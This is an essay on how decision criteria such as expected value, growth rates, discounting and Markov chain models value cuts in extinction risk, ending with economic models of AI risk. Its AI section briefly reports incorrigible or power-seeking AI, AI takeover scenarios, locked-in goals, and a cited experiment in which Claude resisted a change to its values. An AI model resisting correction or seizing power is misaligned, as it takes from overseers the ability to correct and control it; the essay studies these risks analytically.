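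The coin game suggests that the reply creates a new difficulty. After 100 rounds, the player's average growth per round is about −5 per cent, with a standard deviation of nearly 5 percentage points, so the long-run rate doesn't yet describe what will happen to a particular player. The standard deviation falls to half a percentage point only after 10,000 rounds. Someone playing 100 rounds still has to decide how much weight to give the 14 per cent chance of coming out ahead, which is a question about attitudes to risk.

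### How risk aversion rejects the doubling gamble

Risk aversion is enough to justify refusing the doubling gamble, without ergodic theory. Suppose utility is the square root of value, and the world is now worth 1. Accepting has an expected utility of 0.51 × √2 ≈ 0.72, and refusing has a utility of 1. Even slight risk aversion leads to refusal. If utility is value raised to some power, any power below about 0.97 is enough.

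A ceiling on utility also leads to refusal, unless the world's value is still far below the level where the ceiling starts to matter. Under the earlier formula, U = 1 − e^(−N/K), with N now standing for the value of the world, one should refuse once N exceeds 4 per cent of K. But someone who starts with N at a thousandth of K would accept six rounds before refusing the seventh, and the world would have less than a 2 per cent chance of surviving those six.

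Defenders of the ergodic argument may answer that they want to avoid making each additional life count for less, as risk aversion does. On their view, one can remain risk-neutral about single choices, such as how many bednets to buy, and use the growth rate only for repeated, multiplicative ones. All lives would then keep their full value, and the reason for caution would be the danger of repeating the gamble.

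Ford, who wrote the critique with Kay, pointed out in an EA Forum discussion that any finite series of gambles can be described as a single gamble. Two rounds of the coin game are a 25 per cent chance of losing 64 per cent of one's wealth, a 50 per cent chance of losing 10 per cent, and a 25 per cent chance of gaining 125 per cent. The mean result is a gain of about 10 per cent, so a risk-neutral person should accept this when it is described as a single gamble. The same person should refuse it when it is described as two rounds of a repeated game, because the growth rate is negative. The possible results and their probabilities are identical under both descriptions, so a rule that gives different answers needs some further reason why the description matters.

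### Extinction and the logarithm of zero

The growth-rate criterion has a special problem with extinction. If extinction leaves the world with a value of zero, its logarithm is minus infinity. Any gamble with a chance p of extinction then has a growth rate of

(1 − p) × ln k + p × (−∞) = −∞

where k is the factor by which the world's value changes if humanity survives. The result is the same for every p above zero and every finite k.

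| Chance of extinction | Value of the world if it survives | Expected value | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | −∞ |
| 1% | 2 | 1.98 | −∞ |
| One in a billion | 2 | almost 2 | −∞ |
| None | 0.001 | 0.001 | −6.9 |

The criterion can't rank a 1 per cent risk of extinction above a 50 per cent risk. Infinite expected totals cause a similar problem, because a 50 per cent and a 51 per cent chance of survival both score ∞. The criterion also ranks the certain loss of 99.9 per cent of the world's value above a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction.

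Peters and Gell-Mann regard the minus infinity as physically meaningful, since a bankrupt player can never recover. This makes sense for a gambler who can decline every bet that risks bankruptcy. But humanity can't eliminate its risk of extinction by declining to gamble, because asteroids and other natural dangers remain. Every option, including doing nothing, therefore scores minus infinity.

One repair is to give extinction a tiny positive value e instead of zero. All the growth rates are then finite, but the answers depend on e, and the theory gives no basis for choosing it. Suppose a technology carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. If e is one millionth of the world's present value, the technology has to make the world 15 per cent better to be worth having. If e is 10^−100 of that value, it has to make the world about ten times better.

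Another repair is to compare the options as e shrinks towards zero. Once e is small enough, the option with the lower risk of extinction always ranks higher, so a 1 per cent risk does rank above a 50 per cent one. But even a one-in-a-trillion reduction in risk then outweighs any finite benefit. This is fanatical in much the same way as infinite expected value, although here the overriding concern is to avoid the worst outcome.

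Ford objected that treating ruin as a special case proves too much. It would imply that if a catastrophic asteroid strike is possible, we should either drop everything else to prevent it or admit that we have no way to make decisions. He also compared two gamblers who have an edge over a casino. One has to leave when their cash runs out, while the other can buy more chips with a credit card. Only the first can be ruined, at least for the evening, but it is implausible that ordinary analysis therefore doesn't apply to the first gambler's choices.

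### Growth rates and infinite expectations

Taking logarithms does make some infinite expectations finite. The earlier prospect, with a 1/2 chance of lasting two centuries, a 1/4 chance of four, and so on, has an infinite expected duration, but the expected logarithm of its duration in centuries is ln 4. On a logarithmic scale, it is exactly as good as four centuries for certain.

Larger prizes can make the expected logarithm infinite again. With a 1/2 chance of e², a 1/4 chance of e⁴, a 1/8 chance of e⁸ and so on, where e is now the base of natural logarithms, each possible result adds 1 to the expected logarithm. Menger used this example to argue that utility must have a ceiling. Peters and Gell-Mann reject his argument as invalid, pointing out that someone with logarithmic utility would never pay so much for a ticket that the smallest prize would leave them bankrupt.

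Defenders of the ergodic argument are right about the price of the ticket, but the expected growth is still infinite at any lower price. They also reply that the infinite case is unrealistic because money is always finite. If that reply works, it also solves the problem for ordinary expected value, which is finite whenever the possible prizes have an upper limit.

### Whether a risk run once is a repeated gamble

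Cowen's version of the doubling gamble has a 90 per cent chance of doubling the value of the world in the first round, but almost certainly ends the world if people play 200 times. An argument from what typically happens therefore favours playing one round but not many, and a transition risk comes only once.

Peters and Gell-Mann say their methods offer little insight into one-off gambles. They think people rarely face such gambles, because each gamble affects what a person can do afterwards. Their example of an exception is a bet on a coin toss after which the player drops dead. A one-off extinction risk fits this description only partly, because humanity will face other gambles if it survives.

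The framework has since become more formal. *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) uses a definition from Peters and his colleague Alexander Adamou, in which a gamble consists of a set of possible results, their probabilities and a duration. A game played only once can meet this definition if its length counts as the duration. But the paper adds that a set of gambles doesn't determine a utility function on its own. One also has to specify how the results would accumulate over time, which a single event doesn't determine.

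The argument from repetition applies better to a policy that people will follow many times. Suppose a government approves every new technology that makes the world 2 per cent better and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. If the risks are independent, the chance of survival is 99 per cent after one approval but only 37 per cent after 100. A regulator who looks at each technology separately could easily miss this cumulative risk.

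Expected value theory can also evaluate the whole policy. After 100 approvals, the expected value of the world is about 2.65 times what it was, so a risk-neutral government would still approve them all. A government with square-root utility would reject even the first, because 0.99 × √1.02 is just below 1.

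## Extinction as an absorbing state

The growth-rate criterion gives a score of minus infinity to every policy that leaves some risk of extinction. Another approach is to treat extinction as one of several possible states of the world, and to calculate how long humanity spends in the others before going extinct.

A Markov chain is a set of states with a probability of moving from each state to each of the others in a single step. These probabilities depend only on the present state. An absorbing state is a state the chain never leaves. *Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains* introduces the idea with a model of hospital patients, who move back and forth between healthy and sick until they die. Moves in that model can happen at any moment, but steps of one century are easier to work through by hand.

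### The fundamental matrix

Let Q be the table of probabilities for moves among the states that aren't absorbing. Multiplying Q by itself k times gives the chance of being in each of those states k steps from now. Adding up these chances over all steps gives the expected number of steps in each state:

N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)^−1

The identity matrix I represents the chain's starting step. N is called the fundamental matrix. Each of its rows corresponds to one starting state, and the sum of the row is the expected time until absorption from that state. If the chain has several absorbing states, let R be the matrix of probabilities of moving directly into each one. NR then gives the probability of ending in each absorbing state.

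The Simple Model is the smallest case, with only one state besides extinction, so Q is the single number 1 − r and N is 1/r.

### A chain with peril and safety

The next chain has invented numbers and steps of one century. Humanity starts in peril.

| From | To peril | To safety | To extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peril | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| Safety | 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 100% |

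Humanity leaves peril with probability 25 per cent a century, so it spends 1/0.25 = 4 centuries there on average. Ten of those 25 points lead to safety, which makes the chance of ever reaching it 40 per cent. Safety lasts 1,000 centuries on average, so it adds 400. The top row of N is therefore 4 and 400, and the expected duration is 404 centuries. (This counts the century in which extinction happens. Counting only completed centuries gives 403.)

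Suppose a programme cuts this century's extinction risk from 15 to 14 per cent and raises the chance of staying in peril from 75 to 76 per cent. This moves one percentage point of probability from extinction to peril, which has an expected 404 centuries ahead, so the gain is 0.01 × 404 = 4.04 centuries. If the risk were 15 per cent in every century forever, the same cut would add only 0.01/0.15 ≈ 0.067 centuries. The possibility of reaching safety makes the cut about 60 times as valuable.

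Sittler works out a similar case in which the risk falls on a fixed date. It is 10 per cent a century for ten centuries and 0.1 per cent a century afterwards, which gives an expected duration of about 350 centuries. Halving this century's risk adds about 20 centuries, compared with half a century if the risk stays at 10 per cent forever.

The chain also gives a value to other changes.

| Change | Centuries gained |
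|---|---|
| This century, one point moves from extinction to staying in peril | 4.04 |
| This century, one point moves from staying in peril to safety | 5.96 |
| This century, one point moves from extinction to safety | 10 |
| The extinction risk is 14% instead of 15% in every century of peril | 16.8 |
| The extinction risk in safety is 0.05% instead of 0.1% | 400 |

With these numbers, raising the chance of reaching safety sooner by one percentage point does more good than merely lowering the chance of extinction this century by one point. Halving the risk that remains after safety is reached would do far more good than either, although it may be impossible for anyone alive now.

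The figures also depend on the assumption that a civilisation in safety cannot fall back into peril. Suppose it has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so each century, on top of its 0.1 per cent risk of extinction. The chance of ever reaching safety is still 40 per cent, but the expected duration drops from 404 centuries to 255, and the one-point cut adds 2.55 centuries in expectation.

### Whether averting one catastrophe leads to a long future

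A common objection is that averting a catastrophe may only move probability from futures that end soon to futures that end slightly later. A pen missing from a desk is far more likely to be elsewhere in the house than millions of kilometres away. Likewise, on this view, when a future with almost no value becomes less likely, the probability should mostly go to futures that are only slightly better.

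The chain partly supports this. Of the one percentage point of probability that the programme saves, 0.6 points go to histories that still end during the period of peril, after another four centuries on average. These contribute only 0.024 of the 4.04 centuries gained. Nearly all the gain comes from the other 0.4 points, which go to histories that reach safety and last about a thousand centuries.

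The objection is therefore to the assumption that a civilisation that has just escaped a catastrophe is as likely as any other to move from peril to safety. The chain includes this assumption because its probabilities depend only on the present state. We can drop it by giving the rescued civilisation its own state, with the usual 15 per cent risk of extinction but a different chance of reaching safety.

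| Rescued civilisation's chance of reaching safety, per century | Its expected duration in centuries | Value of the one-point cut in centuries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 0.067 |
| 0.1% | 13.2 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 68.8 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 404 | 4.04 |

If rescued civilisations never reach safety, the value falls to what it would be under a constant risk. The objection is right that multiplying a cut in risk by the value of the whole future assumes the last row. But it needs a reason why a rescue would leave humanity in a worse position than other survivors. Sometimes there is one, for example if the only way to prevent a catastrophe were to give up the technology that safety depends on. In other cases there is none. A healthy 22-year-old castaway who survives a dangerous sea crossing on a raft gains decades of life, because the crossing doesn't make the later years more dangerous.

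A low chance of reaching safety matters less if safety lasts a very long time. Bentham's Bulldog thinks advanced AI might make extinction nearly impossible for billions of years. If safety lasted a billion years on average and a rescued civilisation had only a 0.1 per cent chance per century of reaching it, the one-point cut would still add about 660 centuries.

### The average over time

So far the measure has been the expected total. An ergodic analysis would instead use the average value per century over a very long time. In this example, each century before extinction has a value of 1 and each century after it has a value of 0.

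As long as safety carries any fixed risk, extinction is eventually certain. Every history has a finite number of good centuries followed by endless empty ones, so its long-run average is zero. Over the first 10,000 centuries the expected average is at most 404/10,000, or about 0.04, and over the first million it is at most 0.0004. The long-run average is zero with or without the programme, so it can't be used to rank the two options, but the programme raises the expected total from 404 to 408.04.

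If safety is permanent, the chain has two absorbing states. Without the programme, it ends in extinction with probability 60 per cent and in safety with probability 40 per cent. The expected total is now infinite with or without the programme, so it no longer ranks the two options. The expected long-run average equals the chance of reaching safety, which the programme raises from 0.40 to 0.10 + 0.76 × 0.40 = 0.404, so the average now correctly ranks the programme higher.

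However, a history that reaches safety has a long-run average of 1 and one that doesn't has an average of 0, so no single history has an average of 0.40. That figure is a mean over parallel histories, the kind of average Peters objects to. The time average is useful for comparing extinction risks only once we take its expected value, so using it doesn't avoid averaging over histories.

The long-run average also depends on whether the extinction risk in safety is exactly zero or just very small, a difference nobody could ever observe. If that risk is s per century, humanity's expected duration is 4 + 0.4/s centuries. At a risk of one in a billion, humanity lasts about 400 million centuries on average, and the one-point cut adds about four million, but the long-run average is still zero. At a risk of exactly zero, it jumps to 0.40. If extinction is impossible in safety but humanity has a 0.1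 per cent chance per century of returning to peril, the long-run average is zero again, because humanity is certain to die out eventually, after 673 centuries on average.

This kind of jump also occurs in Markov decision processes, which are Markov chains where a decision-maker's choices affect the probabilities and the rewards. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that a small change in policy can drastically change the average reward, and that the average ignores anything gained in a finite time. Under any fixed risk of extinction, the average therefore ignores everything humanity ever achieves.

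### Discounting less and less

A standard result connects the two criteria. Discount each century's value by a factor γ for every century of delay, and let γ rise towards 1, so that the discount 1 − γ shrinks towards zero. In a chain with finitely many states, the discounted total has the form

V(γ) = g/(1 − γ) + h + e(γ)

where g is the expected long-run average, h is a constant called the bias, and e(γ) is an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces this expansion to the mathematicians Miller and Veinott. Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ leaves g in the limit, so the rescaled discounted total tends to the time average.

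| Discount per century | Total if safety has a 0.1% risk | Rescaled | Total if safety is permanent | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38.9 | 0.389 | 42.3 | 0.423 |
| 0.1% | 203 | 0.203 | 402 | 0.402 |
| 0.01% | 368 | 0.037 | 4,002 | 0.400 |
| 0.001% | 400 | 0.004 | 40,002 | 0.400 |

The top row uses a discount rate of about 0.01 per cent a year, Ng's upper limit. At that rate, the two totals differ by less than a tenth, so whether safety is permanent hardly matters.

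The bias, h, is the sum of the differences between each period's expected reward and the long-run average, g. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) explains that the bias supplements the average, since two policies with the same average may have very different rewards along the way. When safety is permanent, each of the four expected centuries in peril has a value of 1, which is 0.6 above the average of 0.40, so h is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. When safety carries a fixed risk, g is zero, so h is the expected total of 404.

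The expected total and the time average are therefore two terms of the same expansion. As the discount rate approaches zero, we rank policies first by g and break ties by h. If safety still carries a fixed risk of extinction, every policy has the same g, so we compare expected totals. If safety is permanent, we compare the chance of reaching it and use benefits along the way to break ties. For example, a policy that makes life in peril 10 per cent better leaves g at 0.40 but raises h from 2.4 to 2.8.

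The mathematician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that if the numbers of states and actions are finite, some policy is best for every discount factor close enough to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik summarise a proof. The difference between two policies' discounted totals is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor γ. Unless this difference is always zero, it equals zero at only a finite number of points, and the ranking of the two policies can't change after the last of them. It is enough to compare policies that always take the same action in the same state, and a finite problem has only finitely many of these, so beyond some discount factor none of the rankings change. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) adds that the range of discount factors from 0 to 1 splits into a finite number of segments, each with its own best policy.

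The factor may have to be very close to 1 for the one-point cut to be better than an enormous benefit today, such as one worth five centuries at the present level. If safety has a 0.1 per cent risk, the benefit today is better at every discount rate, because the cut can never be worth more than 4.04 centuries. If safety is permanent, the cut is better only when the discount rate is below about 0.08 per cent a century, which is less than a tenth of Ng's upper limit.

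When safety is permanent, the limit is as fanatical as Ord's infinite numbers, and the expansion has almost the same form as one of them. In his notation, the chain with permanent safety is worth 0.4ω + 2.4 minus an infinitely small amount, so g becomes the coefficient of ω and h becomes the finite remainder.

Shrinking the discount can also rank some pairs that overtaking can't. Of the two streams whose running totals kept passing each other, the stream 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … has a higher discounted total than 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … for every γ below 1. The ranking rests on a slight advantage, (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

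### Averages among survivors

An ergodic analysis of a world where extinction is certain can still use the histories that haven't ended yet. Biologists do this for populations that will eventually die out but may last a long time first. *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes* (Méléard and Villemonais 2011) defines a quasi-stationary distribution as a probability distribution over the states before extinction that stays the same over time, given that the population has survived. If a population starts with this distribution, its extinction rate is constant. The paper connects this to mortality plateaus, where death rates sometimes stop rising at advanced ages.

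In the chain with peril and safety, the survivors change as follows.

| Centuries from now | Chance of surviving until then | Chance of being in peril, given survival | Extinction risk in the next century, given survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 15% |
| 5 | 54% | 44% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 43% | 13% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 40% | 0.8% | 0.22% |
| 50 | 38% | almost 0 | 0.10% |

The quasi-stationary distribution puts all the probability on safety, and the risk settles at 0.1 per cent a century. The decline in risk is partly real, because some civilisations reach safety, and partly a selection effect, because those that stay in peril tend to go extinct.

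The best case for an ergodic analysis is a chain that has finitely many states before extinction and can move between any two of them. Conditioning such a chain never to go extinct produces a new process that is ergodic, as Méléard and Villemonais explain. *Quasi-ergodic limits for finite absorbing Markov chains* (Colonius and Rasmussen, 2020) extends the analysis of time averages to chains with one-way moves, such as the move from peril to safety. Its results imply that the share of time survivors have spent in peril tends to zero as their survival time grows.

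But conditioning on survival excludes extinction, the outcome the programme is meant to prevent. If every century of survival has a value of 1, the average among surviving histories is 1 whatever the risk. The one-point cut in risk changes how many histories survive, but the conditional average doesn't depend on that number.

Using the long-run average among survivors to choose policies could be disastrous. Suppose a policy doubles the value of each century in safety but raises the extinction risk in peril from 15 to 80 per cent a century, while the chance of moving to safety stays at 10 per cent. The average among survivors doubles from 1 to 2, but the chance of ever reaching safety falls from 40 to 11 per cent, and the expected total falls from 404 to 223.

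An example from Colonius and Rasmussen shows that the average share of time survivors have spent in danger can also understate the danger they still face. A chain starts in a secure state, may move to a dangerous one, and can go extinct only from there. Suppose it leaves the secure state with probability 1 per cent per step and, once in danger, goes extinct with probability 10 per cent per step. Among histories that have lasted a very long time, one in ten is in danger. Yet the average share of their past spent in danger is close to zero, because few histories survive a long stay there.

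The survivors' pattern may also take too long to appear. Méléard and Villemonais simulate a population of up to 100 members with a constant chance of sudden extinction. When the extinction rate is low, the population comes close to the quasi-stationary pattern while it is still very unlikely to have gone extinct. When the rate is 500 times higher, it comes equally close only once its chance of having survived is below about 1 in 3 million. In the worked chain, 60 per cent of histories end without reaching safety, so the survivors' long-run pattern doesn't describe most of humanity's possible futures.

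Some processes have no quasi-stationary distribution. Méléard and Villemonais give the example of a population where each member has one child on average. It is certain to die out, but its expected lifetime is infinite. Wilkinson's settlements behave the same way when they found new ones exactly as fast as they die out. Conditioning on survival therefore doesn't help with the model where expected value was undefined.

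### The criteria compared

The table applies each criterion to a one-percentage-point cut in this century's extinction risk. Every century before extinction has a value of 1, and each arrow points from the score without the cut to the score with it. In the last column, the hazard rates in successive centuries are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, as in Ord's series, and the cut lowers the first from 50 to 49 per cent.

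| Criterion | Constant 15% risk | Peril, then safety with a 0.1% risk | Peril, then permanent safety | Hazard rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 6.67 → 6.73 | 404 → 408.04 | ∞ → ∞ | ∞ → ∞ |
| Expected long-run average | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0.40 → 0.404 | 0 → 0 |
| Discounted total, as the discount shrinks to zero | gain tends to 0.067 | gain tends to 4.04 | gain grows without limit | gain grows without limit |
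| Average among survivors | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Growth rate | −∞ → −∞ | −∞ → −∞ | −∞ → −∞ | −∞ → −∞ |

In the last column, the expected total and the long-run average are the same with or without the cut, so neither can rank one option above the other. The shrinking discount still ranks the cut as an improvement. Blackwell's theorem doesn't guarantee this result, because it assumes finitely many states, and a hazard rate that changes every century requires infinitely many.

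## What the analyses imply for work on AI risk

In the chain with peril and safety, nearly all the value of a one-point cut in extinction risk came from histories that later reached safety. Work on AI risk has that kind of value only if surviving the arrival of advanced AI leads to a long and good future. Whether it does depends on when AI's dangers come, what threatens humanity afterwards, and what sort of future the survivors get.

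### AI as a transition risk and a state risk

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models the arrival of transformative AI, defined as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. A misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with human flourishing, could cause extinction as soon as it takes over. A system with good goals could cause it much later if it is incorrigible, meaning that it resists correction when its goals turn out to be wrong. The danger could also increase gradually, as an AI-run economy produces side effects that nobody controls. Immediate extinction is a transition risk, while the side effects are a state risk that gets worse as the economy grows.

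For the two kinds of system failure, they calculate the total risk as

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

where p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over the main decisions, p₃ the chance that it is misaligned from the start, and p₄ the chance that an initially aligned system isn't corrigible. If all four are 50 per cent, the total is about 19 per cent, and a third of it comes from later failures. If AI is certain to arrive, p₂ and p₃ are 30 per cent and p₄ is 50 per cent, the total is about the same, but more than half of it comes from later failures. People who agree on the total can therefore disagree about whether to concentrate on the transition or on what follows it.

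Discounting also affects one-off and lasting risks differently. A one-off risk p reduces the future's expected value by a fraction p at any discount rate. With constant welfare and a discount rate ρ, a lasting yearly hazard m reduces it by the fraction m/(ρ + m). At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a hazard of 0.01 per cent a year reduces expected value by 0.33 per cent, less than a one-off risk of 1 per cent does. At a discount rate of 0.1 per cent, the same hazard reduces it by 9 per cent.

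If AI poses both a one-time risk at the transition and a continuing risk afterwards, the continuing risk limits how much a safer transition can achieve. If the transition risk were 10 per cent and all other risks came to 0.01 per cent per century afterwards, cutting the transition risk by one percentage point would add 100 centuries to humanity's expected future. If AI also added a continuing risk of 1 per cent per century, the same cut would add just under one century. Halving AI's continuing risk would add about 87 centuries, but someone would have to keep it halved for as long as humanity lasts.

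### The time of perils

In Thorstad's model of the time of perils hypothesis, humanity faces a high risk r per century for N centuries and a much lower one ever after. If V_safe is the value of the future once the peril has passed, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

f v[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f r(1 − r)^(N−1) V_safe

The part before the plus sign cannot exceed v, the value of one century, so any astronomical value has to come from V_safe. The table gives the value, in centuries, of a 10 per cent relative cut when r is 20 per cent.

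| Later risk per century | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Every extra century of peril reduces the contribution from V_safe by a fifth. If the peril lasts 50 centuries, even a very safe later world hardly matters, because humanity would almost certainly not reach it.

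The hypothesis is less ad hoc than it may sound, because anyone who puts the risk at 20 per cent a century already has to believe that it rose sharply. At that rate, *Homo sapiens* would have had less than a 10^−290 chance of surviving its 300,000 years so far. The question is whether the risk will fall again. Thorstad thinks the usual reason for believing that the risk is high now is also a reason to think it may not fall. If new technology made the present dangerous, more powerful technology could make the future worse.

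He considers several reasons to expect risk to fall and finds them weak. One is that humanity will grow wiser, for example by acting as a single community. But even if a country with only 5 per cent of the world's people began to act for everyone, it would treat extinction as at most 20 times as important as before. He regards economic growth as the best argument, since richer societies have more reason to pay for safety. But in Aschenbrenner's model consumption drives the risk, whereas AI and engineered pathogens become more dangerous as technology advances. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would prefer to leave the cost to others.

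Space settlement would mainly protect against natural disasters. Ord puts natural risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000 and total risk at 1 in 6. Thorstad doubts that a machine able to control all life on Earth would be defeated by "a few stubborn Martian colonists". Colonies around distant stars might have years of warning before a danger reached them, but they are unlikely to exist for many centuries. In the table, a wait of ten centuries instead of two cuts the value from 160 to 27, even if the later risk is only 0.01 per cent.

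The remaining argument is that AI itself could end the peril, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of one system that suppresses every other danger. Thorstad sets this argument aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions for one paper. He doesn't say that only AI could support the hypothesis, but his objections to the other arguments leave the hypothesis depending mostly on this one.

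Such a system could arrive soon enough, since the forecasts for transformative AI that Growiec and Prettner list range from 2027 to 2047. Showing that the later risk would be low enough is harder, because that risk would include the system's own failures. If the system had a 1 per cent chance per century of failing catastrophically, cutting this century's 20 per cent risk by a tenth would be worth only two centuries, even if the period of high risk ended this century. If the chance of failure were 0.01 per cent, the same cut would be worth 200 centuries. Growiec and Prettner point out that a system's goals could change as it improves itself or builds successors. Locking the goals in place would prevent this, but it would also stop people from correcting a mistake.

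If a benign guardian is possible, alignment research could make humanity safe as well as delay extinction. In the worked chain, moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to continued peril gained 4.04 centuries, while moving it directly to safety gained 10 centuries.

### How likely an AI catastrophe is

The published estimates of the risk from AI that Growiec and Prettner collect range from below 0.01 per cent, from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to above 95 per cent, from the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate is about 50 per cent and Yoshua Bengio's is 20 per cent. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given 10 to 25 per cent, and a group of superforecasters 0.38 per cent. Most of these numbers come from a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI, and they don't all refer to the same event or date.

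In March 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at a mean of 5 per cent, including about 3 percentage points from AI. Forecasters have little incentive to predict extinction, since nobody would be left to reward them for being right. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question.

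Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes one of the main arguments for high estimates of AI risk. The argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals will seek it. Thorstad accepts that power is useful but denies that this is enough. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument depends on a much stronger claim, that a wide range of AI systems would pursue power so far as to disempower humanity permanently.

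Thorstad finds no good support for this claim. Researchers have trained simple agents that learned the wrong goal, such as one that collected keys instead of opening chests. He thinks systems trained on most of human knowledge are much less likely to misunderstand people so badly. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

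Thorstad also discusses a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows, roughly, that most ways of assigning an agent's values to outcomes favour keeping options open over being shut down. He replies that training doesn't assign values at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her.

The reply is effective against arguments that simply count possible goals. The GPT-4o example is weaker, because a model's answer in conversation is poor evidence of what it would do as an agent with a long task and real resources. Growiec and Prettner cite an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude resisted a change to its values, but that is still very far from seizing power. Thorstad concludes that the case for catastrophe is unproven, which is compatible with catastrophe having a probability of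 several per cent.

He concludes that, for longtermism, doubts about AI risk make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive. In the Simple Model, these doubts also make work on other extinction risks more valuable, because they lower the estimated background risk. Ord attributes about 10 of his 16.7 percentage points of risk to AI. If those 10 points disappeared from every century, cutting biological risk by a given fraction would be worth about two and a half times as much.

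### Several permanent outcomes

Growiec and Prettner assign misaligned AI a value of zero because they assume it kills everyone. But humanity could also survive under an AI's control, or become permanently stuck with mediocre values and institutions. These are different absorbing states, and a programme can make one of them more likely without changing the chance of extinction.

In this invented example, a lasting good future scores 100 and has a 20 per cent probability. A permanently mediocre future scores 20 and has a 60 per cent probability. Extinction scores 0 and has a 10 per cent probability. An AI takeover with human survivors scores either 5 or −50 and also has a 10 per cent probability.

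| One percentage point moves | Gain if takeover scores 5 | Gain if takeover scores −50 |
|---|---|---|
| From extinction to the other outcomes, in proportion | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| From extinction to takeover | 0.05 | −0.50 |
| From a mediocre future to a good one | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| From takeover to a good future | 0.95 | 1.50 |

In this example, improving the future of a civilisation that would survive anyway adds more value than preventing extinction. This supports Forethought's objection, in *Beyond Existential Risk*, to treating survival as the only aim. Survival would be a good enough guide if all the futures in which humanity survives were about equally valuable. The comparison depends on the scores and on whether anyone can shift the probabilities. Preventing extinction may be easier than steering a civilisation towards good values.

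If every outcome lasts forever, the expected total is infinite, but the scores can serve as long-run averages and still rank the programmes. If the outcomes last for different lengths of time, the averages can mislead. A stable but mediocre regime with a 0.001 per cent risk of extinction per century would last 100,000 centuries on average, while a free and flourishing civilisation with a 0.1 per cent risk would last 1,000. If the regime scores 20 per century and the civilisation scores 100, the regime has 20 times the expected total value. Risk-neutral totalism therefore ranks the regime higher, which many people would regard as an argument against that view.

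Even an aligned system needs an account of what makes a future good. Growiec and Prettner compare a system that maximises total welfare with one that maximises average welfare. The first might create a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, while the second might keep the population small, perhaps by terrible means. If either system locks in its goals, people who hold the opposite view will think humanity lost most of its future despite surviving the transition.

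### Growth against extinction

None of the economic models of AI risk depends on an infinite future. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, each year of running an advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 times a year's consumption. Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about 6 times a year's consumption for an average American, and this ratio rises as people get richer.

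How long to run the AI depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which is the same quantity as μ in the discount-rate formula. If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic and has no upper limit. Society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to make people 55 times richer. If γ is 2, utility has an upper limit, and society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, society shouldn't run the AI at all, whichever of these values γ takes. The discount rate and the population don't affect these results because the gain and the loss both apply to the whole future.

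In Jones's second model, the risk occurs once, when the AI is introduced. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting, assuming an effective discount rate of 2 per cent, half of which is a person's yearly chance of dying.

| What AI offers | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year instead of 2% | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
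| Growth of 10% and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

When utility has a ceiling, even unlimited consumption justifies only a small existential risk. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because an extra year of life doesn't lose value the way extra consumption does.

A lower discount rate can either raise or lower the acceptable risk from AI. If AI offers only unlimited consumption and γ is 2, the acceptable risk under Jones's formula falls from 7.1 per cent to 0.7 per cent at an effective discount rate of 0.1 per cent, and to 0.07 per cent at Ng's upper limit of 0.01 per cent. But if AI also halves the death rate, a sufficiently low discount rate raises the acceptable risk above 90 per cent, partly because the birth rate stays the same and so the population grows faster forever.

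Jones gives a simpler case in which the number of births is fixed and life expectancy doubles. A utilitarian who doesn't discount would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent in that case. This matches Ord's result for a technology that makes life twice as good. Both calculations assume that people can't get the benefit in a safer way.

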